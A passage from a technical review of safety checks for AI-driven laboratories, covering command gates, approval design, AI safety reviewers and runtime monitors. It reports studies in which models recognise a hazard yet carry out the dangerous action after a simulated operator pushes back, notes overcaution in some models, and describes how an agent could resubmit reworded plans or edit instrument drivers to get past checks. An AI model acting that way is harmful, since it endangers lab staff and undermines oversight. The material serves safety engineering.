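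Rolling back the record can even create a hazard. Suppose the pump stops after adding 2.0 of the 2.5 mL of acid. If the software restores the earlier record, the flask will appear to contain only ethanol. A second attempt would then bring the real contents to 4.5 mL of acid and 8.5 mL in total, both over their limits, while the record would show an acceptable total of 6.5 mL. After a failed action, the software should log what probably happened, keep the flask reserved and wait for a measurement. Similarly, *UniLabOS* moves a deleted item to an archive, keeping its history but preventing anyone from scheduling it.

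Compensation also needs a safety check. Neutralising spilled acid releases heat and sometimes gas. In the pesticide process described earlier, quenching the mixture in water left a much smaller temperature margin than the reaction did. Some actions, such as using up the only sample of a material, have no compensation.

The gate should therefore be strictest just before an action that nobody can reverse. Splitting the action into smaller steps can help. If the pump adds the acid in five portions of 0.5 mL and a balance confirms each one, the software can detect a wrong delivery before the whole dose is in the flask. But the gate then has to check that the laboratory can safely stop after any portion, because some reactions can't be safely stopped partway through.

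### RABIT: rules for robot arms

The best test results for a gate of this kind come from an earlier, simpler system. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) describe a rule-based checker they built for the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where researchers write scripts that move robot arms between devices. Before RABIT, forgotten commands had led to arms breaking the glass door of a device that weighs out powders.

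The team collected its rules from three months of recorded commands, from existing scripts and from the laboratory's researchers. Eleven rules are general. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a device may not exceed its temperature threshold. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, including a rule that a vial must have a stopper before it goes into the centrifuge.

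RABIT intercepts each command and checks whether its preconditions hold. For an arm movement, it can also simulate the path. After the command runs, RABIT reads the devices' status and compares it with the expected state. If anything does not match, it stops the experiment and alerts the user. Wattoo and colleagues note that stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if it leaves an arm holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it.

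To test RABIT, a collaborator pretended to be an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to scripts that ran on a testbed with two cheap arms and cardboard or toy versions of the devices. RABIT detected eight of the changes at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator. It raised no false alarms.

The missed cases show how much a gate depends on its sensors and its model:

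- Two arms collided because RABIT had no accurate shared map of their positions. An attempt to build one was off by 3 cm on average. The team instead let only one arm move at a time, or put a virtual wall between them.
- An arm never picked up its vial, and the experiment continued without one. The gripper had no sensor to show that it was empty.
- A vial hit the platform because RABIT had included the size of the arm but not of the vial it was holding. The team fixed this.
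- An arm could not work out a path to an impossible position, so it silently skipped the move. Its next move might then go straight through an obstacle that the skipped position was meant to avoid.

The initial interception rate of 50% is the fairest measure of how RABIT would handle new mistakes, because the team modified the system after seeing its failures. But that rate comes from 16 errors by one person, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for real use. They also do not say how many safe commands RABIT examined, so the absence of false alarms does not give a reliable false-block rate. Most of the errors RABIT missed were less serious. After the modifications, it caught all six errors that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of three that would have wasted materials.

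The rules add about 0.03 seconds per command, and the simulator about 2 seconds. To set up the system, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team spent another four correcting the entries, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. The team also visited a neighbouring laboratory whose staff had stopped using safety sensors because they might malfunction or raise false alarms. Staff may also switch off a gate that often blocks safe work.

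### PUDA: commands that engineers have reviewed

While RABIT checks what a script tries to do, *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) restricts what an AI agent can request. For each instrument, engineers write and review a driver made up of small commands, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent can list these commands and combine them into a protocol, but it cannot rewrite the driver during a run. PUDA checks that each command exists and has the required inputs, and that the values have the right type and fall within the allowed range.

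This prevents an agent from improvising low-level code for a heater or a motor. But the checks Ren and colleagues describe mostly concern one command at a time, while RABIT's rules cover relationships between devices. In PUDA, a command to move an arm into a device could have a valid name and coordinates even if the device's door was closed. Someone would have to add the door check to the driver or another validator. Similarly, ten permitted additions of 1 mL could overfill a flask unless some program tracked its contents.

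Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not certify chemical safety or guarantee that every command is safe. They leave those tasks to range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and people. They have used PUDA in several materials laboratories but do not report how many faulty commands it stopped, so there is no figure to compare with RABIT's.

The PUDA paper also describes the ban on rewriting drivers as "temporal and procedural". An AI coding agent may help improve a driver between runs, and the new version becomes available after review and a restart. However, the smallest PUDA installation puts the agent, the drivers and the messaging server on one computer. An agent with command-line access to that computer might be able to edit a driver file or contact an instrument directly, unless the operating system prevents it. For hazardous equipment, the drivers should run on a separate machine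 that holds the only credentials for the instruments.

### The Toronto campaign

The University of Toronto study of November 2026 gives the most detailed account of such checks during a real campaign. Researchers prepared the reactions by hand on a 28-well plate, using 24 wells to test six oxidant systems at four strengths and four as controls. The agent chose which wells to put through the analyser, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants.

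Before the campaign, a researcher saw a card listing the objective, the wells, the analysis method and the number of injections, and clicked to approve the campaign. The approved limits also fixed the injection volume. The agent could submit wells, repeat failed measurements and end the campaign within these limits without further permission. It could not approve a campaign, run an unregistered sample, open another user's projects, delete records or change its own history. The researcher could revoke the agent's permission to act at any time with a separate switch.

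Each request passed through three ordinary programs that the language model did not control. The agent service, on the laboratory's server, compared the request with the approved limits. The database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the user's project. The device service, on the computer beside the analyser, checked that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was free. Together they refused or deferred 12 requests.

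| Reason | Refusals | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent service |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent service |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent service |
| The researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 | Agent service |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The queue was full | 1 | Device service |

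These refusals prevented wasted injections and conflicts over the instrument. They show that the permission and scheduling checks worked, but not how the system would handle a chemical hazard.

The device service also blocked a repeat measurement after the campaign, because a person was operating the analyser through the manufacturer's own software. A check on the server alone could easily miss this, which is a good reason to keep one close to the equipment. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, however, only the agent service enforced the injection limit, so a fault there could have let extra injections through.

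The agent's longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the recorded timeline, so the software refused nothing for at least seven and a half hours of that period. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can work within its limits for a night. But the reactions were already finished and each standard injection used only 0.2 microlitres, so a mistake would mainly have wasted time. The result does not justify leaving an agent alone with a heated reactor for as long.

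Two wells never produced usable data, probably because the sample had not transferred properly, even though every check had passed and the instrument had run. The agent detected the problem from the measurements, which suggests that a gate should check for evidence of the sample itself before recording an action as successful.

### Protecting the limits themselves

The same campaign exposed a weakness that better checks on commands would not have fixed. When the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, the new number went straight into the database, and the agent service applied it as if someone had approved it in the normal way. Checking every action against a stored limit offers little protection if people can change that limit without approval.

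The change turned out to be unnecessary, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. Another 12 took place outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. Eleven of them came before the approval, and the other was a blank run to develop the method. The total of 32 was above even the higher limit. This was harmless for an analyser, but a limit on solvent, waste or heating time should count every use of the equipment, no matter who starts it or why.

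A digital signature can protect a limit sheet. When the approver accepts the sheet, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the sheet, and signs the hash with a secret key. Before each action, the device service recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. If someone had changed a limit from 20 to 30 in the database, the check would fail and the equipment would not start. The planner, the researcher and whoever manages the database must not have access to the key, or they could sign an altered sheet.

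PUDA can calculate a hash of a project's records, which helps to reveal later changes. The hash does not prevent changes, and a person who can edit the records may also be able to recalculate it. Keeping a copy on a separate machine would make changes harder to hide.

Anyone in the laboratory should be able to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one should require a new signature. After either change, the gate should recheck the commands already in the queue. Signatures do not prevent an administrator from replacing the gate's software, so the limits that are most dangerous to exceed also need an interlock at the device.

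### How often people should approve

People can approve every action, a whole campaign or only the exceptions. Approving every action gives a person the most chances to catch an error, but it becomes impractical in long runs. AutoDNA's longest run had 11,382 steps and took 203.5 hours. If each approval took 30 seconds, an illustrative figure, a person would spend about 95 of those hours approving steps and would probably stop reading them long before the end.

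Ren and colleagues suggest keeping individual approvals for higher-risk actions, which they list as moving instruments, applying voltage, heating a reactor and using up samples. Those actions make up much of what a laboratory does, so in practice the list should be narrower. A reasonable test is whether an action could cause serious harm and whether anyone could reverse it.

Approving a campaign takes much less time, as in Toronto, where one approval covered 20 injections. This works well if the limits are specific and the possible harm within them is small. *Safe-SDL* describes a different version in Osprey, another laboratory control system, where a person approves the whole plan before the hardware starts. The reviewer then knows exactly what will happen, but every change to the plan needs a new approval. If the reviewer approves limits instead, the planner can respond to results within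 them, but the reviewer is less certain what it will do.

With approval by exception, the laboratory runs until the software reports a problem. In *La Agente Óptima*, the same fault twice in a row stops the robot until a person intervenes, even if the software classed it as minor. The system recognises a repeat by the type of error and the device or setting involved. It ignores the text of the error message because the volumes and times in it differ each time. It saves the fault count to disk, so restarting the server does not reset it.

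Calling a person only for exceptions fails when the software doesn't notice the exception. When RABIT's arm had no vial, the software detected no fault, so it would not have called for help. Calls for help are therefore a poor substitute for approving the limits beforehand. For most laboratories, the best arrangement is probably to approve each campaign, require separate approval for the few steps that are both severe and irreversible, and have the software call someone when it detects a fault or lacks information.

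### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval adds little safety if the reviewer sees only a summary such as "optimise the reaction, estimated risk low". The Toronto card had enough information to judge a series of measurements, but a chemist approving a reaction also needs to know what could go wrong. The illustrative request below is for a higher acetic acid cap in the ethyl acetate campaign.

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
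|---|---|
| Change | Acetic acid cap from 3.0 to 3.5 mL per run; nothing else |
| Reason | Yield was still rising at 3.0 mL |
| Closest limit | 7.5 mL of liquid in the flask; limit 8.0 mL |
| Missing information | No heat measurement with more than 3.0 mL of acid |
| Cannot be undone | Adding the acid to the ethanol |
| If the run stops halfway | Heater off; stirring and cooling water stay on |
| Scope | Runs 12 to 20; expires on Friday at 17:00 |

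The entry noting the missing heat measurement is probably the most useful, because it gives the reviewer a reason to ask for a test first. If the planner supplies a predicted temperature, the request should show the range and mark each input as measured or guessed.

Ordinary software should build this view from the final machine commands. A planner's description can be accurate even when its code is wrong, as when AutoDNA's agent left a reagent transfer out of its program. A second language model can look for problems (see the next section), but its comments should appear beside the commands, not replace them. Any change after approval should cancel the approval, as with biological exceptions.

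*Safe-SDL* warns that too much data makes people less vigilant, and that human oversight could become a formality as laboratories get faster and more complex. It recommends highlighting anomalies and decisions while hiding routine information. Laboratories can also record how long each decision takes to check whether reviewers are reading the requests. A forty-step protocol approved in three seconds should be treated as unreviewed.

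## Using AI models as safety reviewers

People have limited time to review plans, and fixed rules cover only the situations someone anticipated. A second AI model could read every plan in full, at any hour, and flag anything that looks dangerous. Whether it should also be able to authorise plans depends on how reliably it recognises hazards and how it responds to them.

### Four different abilities

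A good reviewer needs several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. In the earlier example of a planner that adds bleach to guanidine waste, they would be:

- **Knowing a safety fact.** Guanidine salts and bleach can produce toxic gas.
- **Spotting the hazard in context.** This plan sends the waste from an RNA extraction kit to a bottle that contains bleach. The plan may never mention guanidine.
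- **Choosing a safe action.** The waste should go into a separate, empty bottle.
- **Refusing to proceed.** If there is no separate bottle, the run should stop, even if the user insists that it will be fine.

Most published tests measure only one or two of these, so a high score can be misleading.

### Knowing facts and spotting hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests the first two abilities separately. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes with 3,128 open-ended questions. About half of the open-ended questions ask the model to list hazards, and the rest ask what would happen after a particular unsafe act. An AI judge checked how many of the reference answer's points each hazard list covered.

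The team tested 19 models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% on listing hazards. On average, the models covered 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the problems caused by improper operation. That is a serious weakness in a reviewer of robot plans, because much of its job is to find improper operation.

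One scene involved heating ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o described the fire risk in three different ways but left out burns and the harm from breathing the vapour. The scoring also favoured long answers. The smaller GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it listed more hazards, but GPT-4o overtook it when both had to list the same number. A model that lists every conceivable danger would score well on this kind of test, but it would be useless as a laboratory reviewer because it would object to everything.

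Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. However, somewhat newer models showed a similar gap in *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026). *LABSHIELD* tested 33 models on images from a robot's cameras, with 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and 1,439 questions about those tasks. The models answered multiple-choice questions and also had to identify the unsafe factors, explain the hazard and write a plan.

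| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score | High-risk tasks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

In the high-risk tasks, the right response was to stop and alert someone or to refuse outright. Gemini 3 Pro underestimated the danger in more than one task in five, the lowest rate of the 25 models in the main results. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which matters for the camera-based monitoring in the next section.

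### An AI judge that was too generous

LABSHIELD also tests AI plan review fairly directly, because Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the plans. GPT-4o gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100 for feasibility under the safety constraints, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. Plans written by people averaged 88.4, and 85.4% of them matched the experts' plans.

Some of the plans that didn't match the expert's may still have been safe, but the close agreement on human plans suggests that this is not the main explanation for the gap between scores and matches. GPT-4o's scores were not simply biased toward its own plans, because it also gave high scores to other models' plans. It gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6, though only half of them matched the expert's. If a laboratory had run every plan with a high score, many of those plans would probably have contained mistakes that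 an expert would have caught.

### Refusing dangerous requests

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models refuse harmful requests, using 3,000 prompts, 500 in each of six fields including chemistry, biology and pharmacology. Many prompts referred to regulated substances by technical names or formulas instead of common names. GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke a safety policy.

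Among 26 general-purpose models, the share of answers that broke the policy ranged from 10.6% for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 to 87.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's share was 20.4% overall, 12.2% for chemistry and 41.8% for pharmacology. The team had dropped requests that three weaker models all handled safely, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an unfiltered set of harmful requests.

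The six models with extra scientific training that Jiang and colleagues tested broke the policy in 59% to 92% of cases, possibly because that training made them less likely to refuse. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry test of 13 models, found that safety behaviour also varied with how a molecule was written. Models that could distinguish known controlled drugs from harmless compounds could still do poorly on unfamiliar relatives of those drugs. An AI reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for software that compares chemical structures.

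These tests provide little information about accidents because they use openly harmful requests, such as asking for help with making an explosive, while a plan that would cause an accident usually has an innocent purpose.

### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from robot control. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one laboratory task, the model is told to pour the day's leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declined, a simulated operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard.

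Each of the eleven tasks came in six versions, from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. Across all six models, the share of episodes that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

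A laboratory that chose its planner using chat tests could therefore badly misjudge how the planner would behave with a robot. The results are more encouraging for a reviewer, which comments on a plan but controls nothing. For 90% of the episodes that ended unsafely, the models had flagged the hazard in the single-answer version. They could recognize the hazard but went ahead anyway, sometimes after the operator pushed back. With a reviewer, ordinary software could turn any such warning into a refusal, so the model would not have to maintain its objection under pressure.

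This would also block some harmless plans. Alt found signs of overcaution in the safest models, which sometimes failed to complete tasks with no hazard. The study used only eleven tasks, five of them set in a kitchen, and ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so the exact rates may differ in a real laboratory.

### What AutoLabs checked

AutoLabs has an AI model check procedures before they reach a real laboratory robot. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 configurations of the system, running each ten times on five experiments. The configurations differed in their models, whether several agents shared the work, whether the agents had calculation tools, and how the system checked itself.

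In a guided self-check, the model works through seven separate questions about efficiency, units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition. In an unguided check, it looks for any mistake in the whole procedure, up to five times. Guided checks were better at correcting the steps, while unguided checks were better at correcting the chemical amounts, cutting the error by 37% in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others. Unguided checks also tended to split the water into several unnecessary additions.

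The team compared each procedure with one written by an expert, measuring missing and extra steps, the order of steps, the amount of each chemical in each vial, and settings such as temperature and stirring speed. Neither these measures nor the seven guided checks concerned physical hazards. For example, one experiment heated acids and alcohols to 80 °C, but no guided check covered whether a capped vial could withstand the pressure.

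Panapitiya and colleagues treat the extra water as an inefficiency, which is reasonable when the recipe already contains water. Another of their experiments used lithium hexafluorophosphate, a battery salt that can release toxic hydrogen fluoride on contact with water. Adding unneeded water there could be dangerous, but the scoring would count it as only an extra step.

The team also gave the planner validated procedures from three similar experiments. This improved the steps in one configuration and made them slightly worse in another that already had tools and guided checks. Similarly, most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested became less accurate when given safety documents. Their explanation is that correct but general information can distract a model from the details that matter. Adding a safety manual to the instructions may therefore make a reviewer less accurate, so a laboratory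 should test the reviewer with and without it.

An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the procedures but did not notice that some stirring commands were missing and one cap setting was wrong. The robot carried out the two simplest of the five experiments. One prepared naphthalene solutions for calibrating an instrument, and the other mixed battery electrolytes and warmed them to 40 °C. These runs showed that AutoLabs can produce working procedures for simple mixing, but did not test whether its self-checks would stop a dangerous procedure.

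### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Two copies of the same model learned from the same text, so if that text rarely mentions a hazard, both may miss it. Models from different companies may also miss the same hazards, because they learn from much of the same published material. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific agents, however, uses the same model for its safety checks as for the main agent, to avoid a mismatch between them.

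A checker can also be misled by context it shares with the planner. The unguided checker in AutoLabs receives the entire conversation between the user and the planner, which helps it interpret the request. But if the planner has already explained why a step is safe, the checker may accept that explanation. According to R&D World, the check can repeat until the system is confident that no errors remain. If the model misunderstood something at the start, repeating the check could increase its confidence without correcting the mistake.

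The two models can also share a faulty tool. In one AutoLabs experiment, an agent looked up "ammonia" when it should have looked up "28% ammonia", so it used the wrong concentration in its calculations. A reviewer that repeated the same search would confirm the wrong answer.

No model can correct a false laboratory record if it has no other information. *Labference* (2026), a test of laboratory robots, gives the example of loading two tubes of equal mass into opposite slots of a centrifuge. If the first tube lands in the wrong slot, the second has to go opposite the slot it landed in. A reviewer that reads only the plan would approve the second tube's original slot, and the centrifuge would spin unbalanced.

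A laboratory can make these shared mistakes less likely by using a reviewer from a different developer. It should give the reviewer the final commands and the operating limits, but not the planner's justification. Most importantly, the reviewer needs evidence that the planner did not supply, such as a fresh barcode scan, a weight or a photograph of the centrifuge. The AutoLabs experiments did not measure how much these measures would help.

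### Adding refusals or granting permission

An AI reviewer can have two kinds of authority. It may be able only to reject plans, so that a plan must pass both the fixed rules and the reviewer, or it may also be able to approve them by overruling or replacing the fixed rules.

The table uses invented numbers to compare these arrangements. Of 1,000 plans, 20 are hazardous. The fixed rules stop 15 of those and wrongly block 30 safe plans. The AI reviewer stops 80% of the hazardous plans it reviews and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones.

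| Arrangement | Hazardous plans that run | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 5 | 30 |
| AI can add refusals | 1 | 125 |
| AI can overrule the rules' refusals | 8 | 3 |
| AI replaces the rules | 4 | 98 |

Letting the AI overrule the rules is the most convenient arrangement but also the most dangerous. Replacing the rules with the AI looks slightly safer than using the rules alone, but only because the AI is assumed to catch 80% of hazardous plans. At 70%, six hazardous plans would run. The second row is probably too optimistic because it depends on the AI doing as well on the plans that the rules missed as on the rest. A later section covers how to calculate the combined failure rate when safeguards share weaknesses.

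If an AI reviewer can only refuse, its mistakes mostly waste time. The main exception is a refusal in the middle of a run, which could block an addition needed to make a reaction safe. The reviewer should therefore act before the run starts or at points where it is safe to stop. Staff could also become careless because they expect the AI to catch mistakes, so adding it should not be a reason to remove rules or shorten human review.

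Permission is also easier to abuse. If a reviewer misses a hazard 20% of the time and a planner can reword and resubmit the same plan, the plan has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. The operator in Alt's tests changed some models' decisions just by insisting. A refusal should therefore stand until a person lifts it or a revised plan removes the hazard.

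### Plans that fixed rules miss

The best argument for AI review is that a model can interpret an unusual plan written in ordinary language. A fixed rule can forbid mixing bleach and acid, but it may miss the hazard in "rinse the beaker with whatever is left from this morning". Nobody can write a rule for every such sentence, so a model would be a useful addition even if it caught only half of these hazards.

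The evidence partly supports this. In the SayDo task with leftover bleach, the models acted unsafely in only 15 of 360 episodes, although the instruction mentioned neither bleach nor acid. But an incompatibility table would also catch this hazard if the laboratory tracked the contents of its containers. The models did worse on a less standard problem, in which the robot had knocked over a bacterial culture and had to move a tube standing in the spill. Even in the simplest chat version, 22 of 60 episodes ended unsafely. The models were therefore less reliable on the hazard that a rule would be more likely to miss. In many of those episodes, however, they may still have given a warning that software could have used.

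A laboratory can also use AI to write the fixed rules in advance. LabGuard, described earlier, does this with a specially trained model. In simulations, unsafe events remained in 23.8% of cases with the trained system, 32.4% with a much larger language model without the special training, and 34.2% when Yang and colleagues converted the rules by simple pattern matching. The trained system also intervened wrongly slightly less often than pattern matching (6.2% compared with 8.3%).

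A chemist still has to check each converted rule, but only once, and the software then applies it the same way every time. When an AI reviewer flags a hazard in an unusual plan and a chemist agrees, the chemist can also add a rule for that hazard, so the laboratory does not depend on the model detecting it again.

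## Monitoring an experiment and stopping it safely

Every check described so far takes place before the equipment acts, so it depends on predictions of what will happen. But a new batch of catalyst may speed up a reaction more than the last one did, a thermometer may slip out of the liquid, or a technician may leave a bottle in the robot's path. Reactions also continue while the software waits or after it crashes. A laboratory therefore needs a runtime monitor, which tracks measurements during the run and intervenes when they approach a limit or become unreliable.

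Some failures never appear in the equipment's own log. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in university laboratories, has no sensor to show whether liquid entered the tip. Robots with built-in pressure monitoring cost $100,000 to $300,000. *AEGIS* points a webcam at the OT-2 and pauses the robot when the images look wrong. In live tests with five attempts per condition, it detected a missing tip every time and a partial delivery of red or yellow dye three times out of five. When a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) examined every well instead of only the doubtful ones, it detected all five partial deliveries of each dye. With water, the standard version detected no partial deliveries and the more thorough version detected one. Many reagents are as clear as water, so a laboratory that uses them would need another sensor, such as a balance.

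The OT-2 took about 13 seconds to halt in these tests because it stops only between steps. That delay is harmless for a plate of dye, but a robot arm moving at, say, 0.25 metres per second would travel more than 3 metres in that time. A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects the problem and stops the equipment in time, so its delay matters as much as its accuracy.

### A heating limit that tightens near the boundary

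A simple temperature alarm does nothing until the mixture reaches the limit, when it may be too late. A control barrier function acts earlier by restricting how fast the equipment may approach the limit. *Safe-SDL* proposes these functions as the last software check on commands.

Suppose a flask must stay at or below 80 °C. The safety margin is h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature. The rule is:

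dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is how fast the margin changes, and γ sets how quickly it may shrink. For the flask, this becomes a ceiling on the heating rate:

dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

With γ = 0.1 per minute, the ceilings are:

| Temperature | Margin | Fastest permitted warming |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C per minute |
| 75 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C per minute |
| 78 °C | 2 °C | 0.2 °C per minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | None |
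| 82 °C | −2 °C | Must cool by at least 0.2 °C per minute |

If the flask starts at 70 °C and always warms at the maximum allowed rate, it reaches 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 78.6 °C after twenty. It keeps getting closer to 80 °C without crossing it.

*Safe-SDL* uses the rule to filter the planner's commands, replacing any forbidden command with the closest permitted one. At 70 °C, it would cut a command for 3 °C per minute to 1 °C per minute but leave a command for 0.5 °C per minute unchanged. The filter therefore allows most commands when the flask is far from the limit.

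The guarantee holds only if the equipment can do what the rule requires. Suppose the mixture is at 78 °C, the heater is off and the cooling is at full power, but the reaction still warms the flask by 1 °C per minute. That exceeds the ceiling of 0.2 °C per minute, and no control action can satisfy the rule. The flask will pass 80 °C in two minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up.

The problem began well before 78 °C. If the reaction warms the flask by at least 1 °C per minute regardless of cooling, no cooling setting can satisfy the rule above 70 °C. Raising γ to 1 per minute would permit 2 °C per minute at 78 °C, but this would only delay the failure until 79 °C, with one minute left before the temperature limit. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a system with limited controls may be unable to stay within its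 safe region.

The remedy is to restrict the laboratory to states from which cooling can still control the temperature. For a reaction, this usually means using the heat estimates described earlier to limit both the temperature and the amount of unreacted reagent in the flask. If the software finds no permitted command, it should default to stopping the feed and applying full cooling, because keeping the last command could leave the pump running.

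Another difficulty is that heaters act slowly. The basic method assumes that a command immediately changes how fast the margin shrinks. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls this assumption restrictive and says it does not hold for most robot safety limits. It often fails for heated flasks too. An electric heater warms a metal block, which warms the liquid, so a block at 100 °C keeps heating a flask at 78 °C after the power goes off. More elaborate barrier functions account for this delay, but limiting the block's temperature as well is a simpler precaution.

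The thermometer's error also reduces the margin. If the thermometer can read 2 °C too low, the true temperature could be 72 °C when the reading is 70 °C, so the software should use a margin of 8 °C and a ceiling of 0.8 °C per minute.

### Combining temperature, force and distance

A robot working beside a hot flask has several limits to respect at once, and they come in different units. The runtime design for Safe-SDL, by Zhang and colleagues, handles them with signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measurements behave over time. Their main rule is:

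always, from time 0 to τ: T ≤ T_crit and F ≤ F_max and d ≥ d_safe

Here T is temperature, F is the contact force and d is the distance between the robot and protected labware. All three conditions must hold throughout the period. The notation can also express deadlines. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a robot that must stop within a set time whenever an obstacle enters its safety radius.

To see how close the laboratory is to breaking the rule, the monitor divides each margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result:

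m = the smallest of (T_crit − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F and (d − d_safe)/s_d

The table works through an illustrative reading.

| Measurement | Reading | Limit | Scale | Scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 74 °C | At most 80 °C | 10 °C | 0.6 |
| Contact force | 4 N | At most 10 N | 5 N | 1.2 |
| Distance | 165 mm | At least 150 mm | 50 mm | 0.3 |

The smallest margin is 0.3, for distance. If the monitor's threshold for intervening is 0.2, the work continues. If the arm then moves to 158 mm from the flask, the distance margin falls to 0.16 and the monitor intervenes. The design uses the smallest margin because the average of the three would still be 0.65, well above the threshold. The score over a period is also the lowest value reached, so high values at other times cannot offset a brief drop.

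The scales determine when the monitor acts. With a threshold of 0.2, the scales in the table leave reserves of 2 °C, 1 N and 10 mm, so the monitor intervenes above 78 °C, above 9 N or below 160 mm. If someone changed the distance scale from 50 mm to 10 mm, the arm could come within 152 mm before the monitor intervened. It is easiest to choose the reserves first, from the sensor errors and stopping distances, and then calculate the scales.

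The score also doesn't account for the direction of change. A flask that has been at 77 °C for an hour gets the same temperature margin as one passing 77 °C at 5 °C per minute. A barrier function would treat the two flasks very differently, so it makes sense to use one alongside the score.

The design by Zhang and colleagues has not yet been systematically validated on hardware. They note that an experiment could break a limit between two readings, and that the delays and measurement errors need checking on the actual equipment. They also specify that monitoring should continue independently of the AI model, including during long waits, but their pseudocode calls the monitor once per cycle, before the model chooses its next action. A programmer who copied it literally would have no monitoring while the model was choosing an action. The monitor should run as a separate program, preferably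 on a separate computer.

### When the readings are old

A temperature reading within the safe range is reassuring only if it is recent. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the software blocks waiting commands and starts a safe response chosen in advance if the safety margin is too small, if safety data are out of date or invalid, or if it stops receiving the heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a device or program is still running.

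The maximum acceptable age of a sensor reading depends on how fast the measured value can change. If a flask is 6 °C below its limit and can warm by at most 5 °C per minute, it could reach the limit 72 seconds after the last reading, so the software has to act well before then. If the flask is only 1 °C below its limit, it could get there in 12 seconds. A single timeout for every sensor would be too slow for some hazards and cause needless stops for others.

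The software also needs synchronized clocks to calculate a reading's age. In the *AEGIS* set-up, the robot's clock and the computer's clock typically differed by about 25 seconds. Without a correction, a program could accept a temperature from 25 seconds ago as current. *AEGIS* measures the difference at the start of each run and corrects for it. Zhang and colleagues propose recording clock offsets and drift with the data.

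A broken sensor can also keep sending fresh timestamps. For example, a thermometer that has fallen out of the flask may report a steady 25 °C every second, and a check on age alone would accept every reading. The monitor could catch this by comparing the thermometer with a second one, or by checking whether the temperature has risen after the heater has been on for several minutes. When software fills gaps in the data with estimates, as it sometimes does, the estimates should keep a label identifying them as such, as Zhang and colleagues require. Otherwise a sensor that failed an hour ago could appear to be working.

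### PREVENT: cameras and gas sensors on a robot

*PREVENT* reports tests of a monitor on real hardware. At the University of Liverpool, a mobile robot carried one camera on its base, another on its gripper, and two sensors for solvent vapour. While the robot drove, the monitor continuously checked the 70 cm of floor ahead and the surrounding air. Before the robot picked up or put down a rack, the monitor checked the air and photographed the target.

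One image model classifies the scene as normal or abnormal, and a second identifies the problem if the scene is abnormal. The robot then continues, pauses for a second check before resuming, or stops and waits for a person. If it stops, the person receives a picture and the sensor readings.

The researchers staged hazards during a workflow for analysing powders. They put spills, gloves and broken glass in the robot's way, and left vials uncapped or knocked over. They used ethanol, acetone and isopropanol, which are flammable but not very toxic. In 60 runs, half of them with a hazard, the system detected every hazard and raised no false alarms. Without the system, the robot failed in every run with a hazard, either by hitting something or by handling unsafe labware.

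This is a good result, but 30 hazards is a small sample. A system that misses 10% of hazards would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. The researchers had also used 54 earlier runs to choose the best combination of sensors, and the models had learned from about 5,000 pictures of the same three tasks. According to the paper, the system would need further training before it could handle other tasks.

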